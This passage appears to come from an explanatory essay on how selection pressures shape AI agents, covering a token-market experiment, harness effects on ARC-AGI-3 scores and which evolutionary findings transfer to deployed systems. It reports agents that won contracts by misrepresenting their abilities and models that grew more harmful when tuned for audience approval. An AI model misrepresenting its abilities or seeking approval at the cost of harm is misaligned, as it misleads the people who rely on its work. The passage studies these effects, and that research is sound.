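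The 10 per cent figure would probably have changed if the experiment had run for more rounds. Agents in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. In the accuracy market, where agents broke even at 80 per cent accuracy, the average agent was by then earning 70 units a round.

This experiment supports part of each side's case in the debate over Hendrycks. A harmful trait spread although nobody wanted it and no agent was pursuing its own interests. But equally harsh competition produced accurate agents when the market penalized errors. Someone running the token market could check the answers and fine errors, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that people often can't or don't verify an agent's work.

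They used only one base model, with extended reasoning switched off. A model that could use a calculator might give short answers without losing accuracy, in which case the same market would have a different effect.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe experiments in which systems adapt without selection among agents. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts, and the agents won more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned competing models to win an audience's approval, which also increased the models' harmful behaviour. Learning produced the undesirable traits in both cases, but selection could spread them if people copied the most successful agents.

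### One model in two harnesses

A deployed system also includes a harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

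This difference concerns measurement, not evolution, because nothing reproduced or died out between the two tests. It matters here because anyone who compares systems can mistake an effect of the harness for an effect of the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on the other harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol.

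Users choose whole systems, so their choices select for harnesses as well as models. If a company improves its harness and gains customers, a researcher who records only model names will wrongly attribute the gain to the model.

### Which kinds of claim transfer

Claims about what selection can do are the easiest to transfer to deployed AI systems, because one sound example, such as Ofria's organisms, is enough to prove them. The deployed population must still give selection a similar way to produce the result. Tierra's parasites, for instance, depended on being allowed to run a neighbour's code.

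A finding that a change raises or lowers some outcome applies to another system only if the same conditions hold there. For example, charging for tokens lowers accuracy only if the model needs to write out its working, nobody penalizes wrong answers, and people copy the most profitable agents. Survival of the flattest suggests that if people rewrite prompts heavily each time they copy them, a mediocre prompt that survives careless editing may displace a better but more fragile one. Researchers could test this with Pilgrim and colleagues' set-up by varying how much the model changes each prompt.

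Rates and frequencies hardly transfer, because they depend on nearly every design variable. Even with the same model and settings, cooperation evolved in some of Vallinder and Hughes's runs and not in others. A count of generations does not give a rate of change, though Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly partly because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. In Avida, for example, the logic operation EQU never evolved in thousands of generations when it was the only operation rewarded. To estimate how fast a trait will spread among deployed agents, researchers would have to measure how often people copy those agents, how much they change them and which ones they keep.
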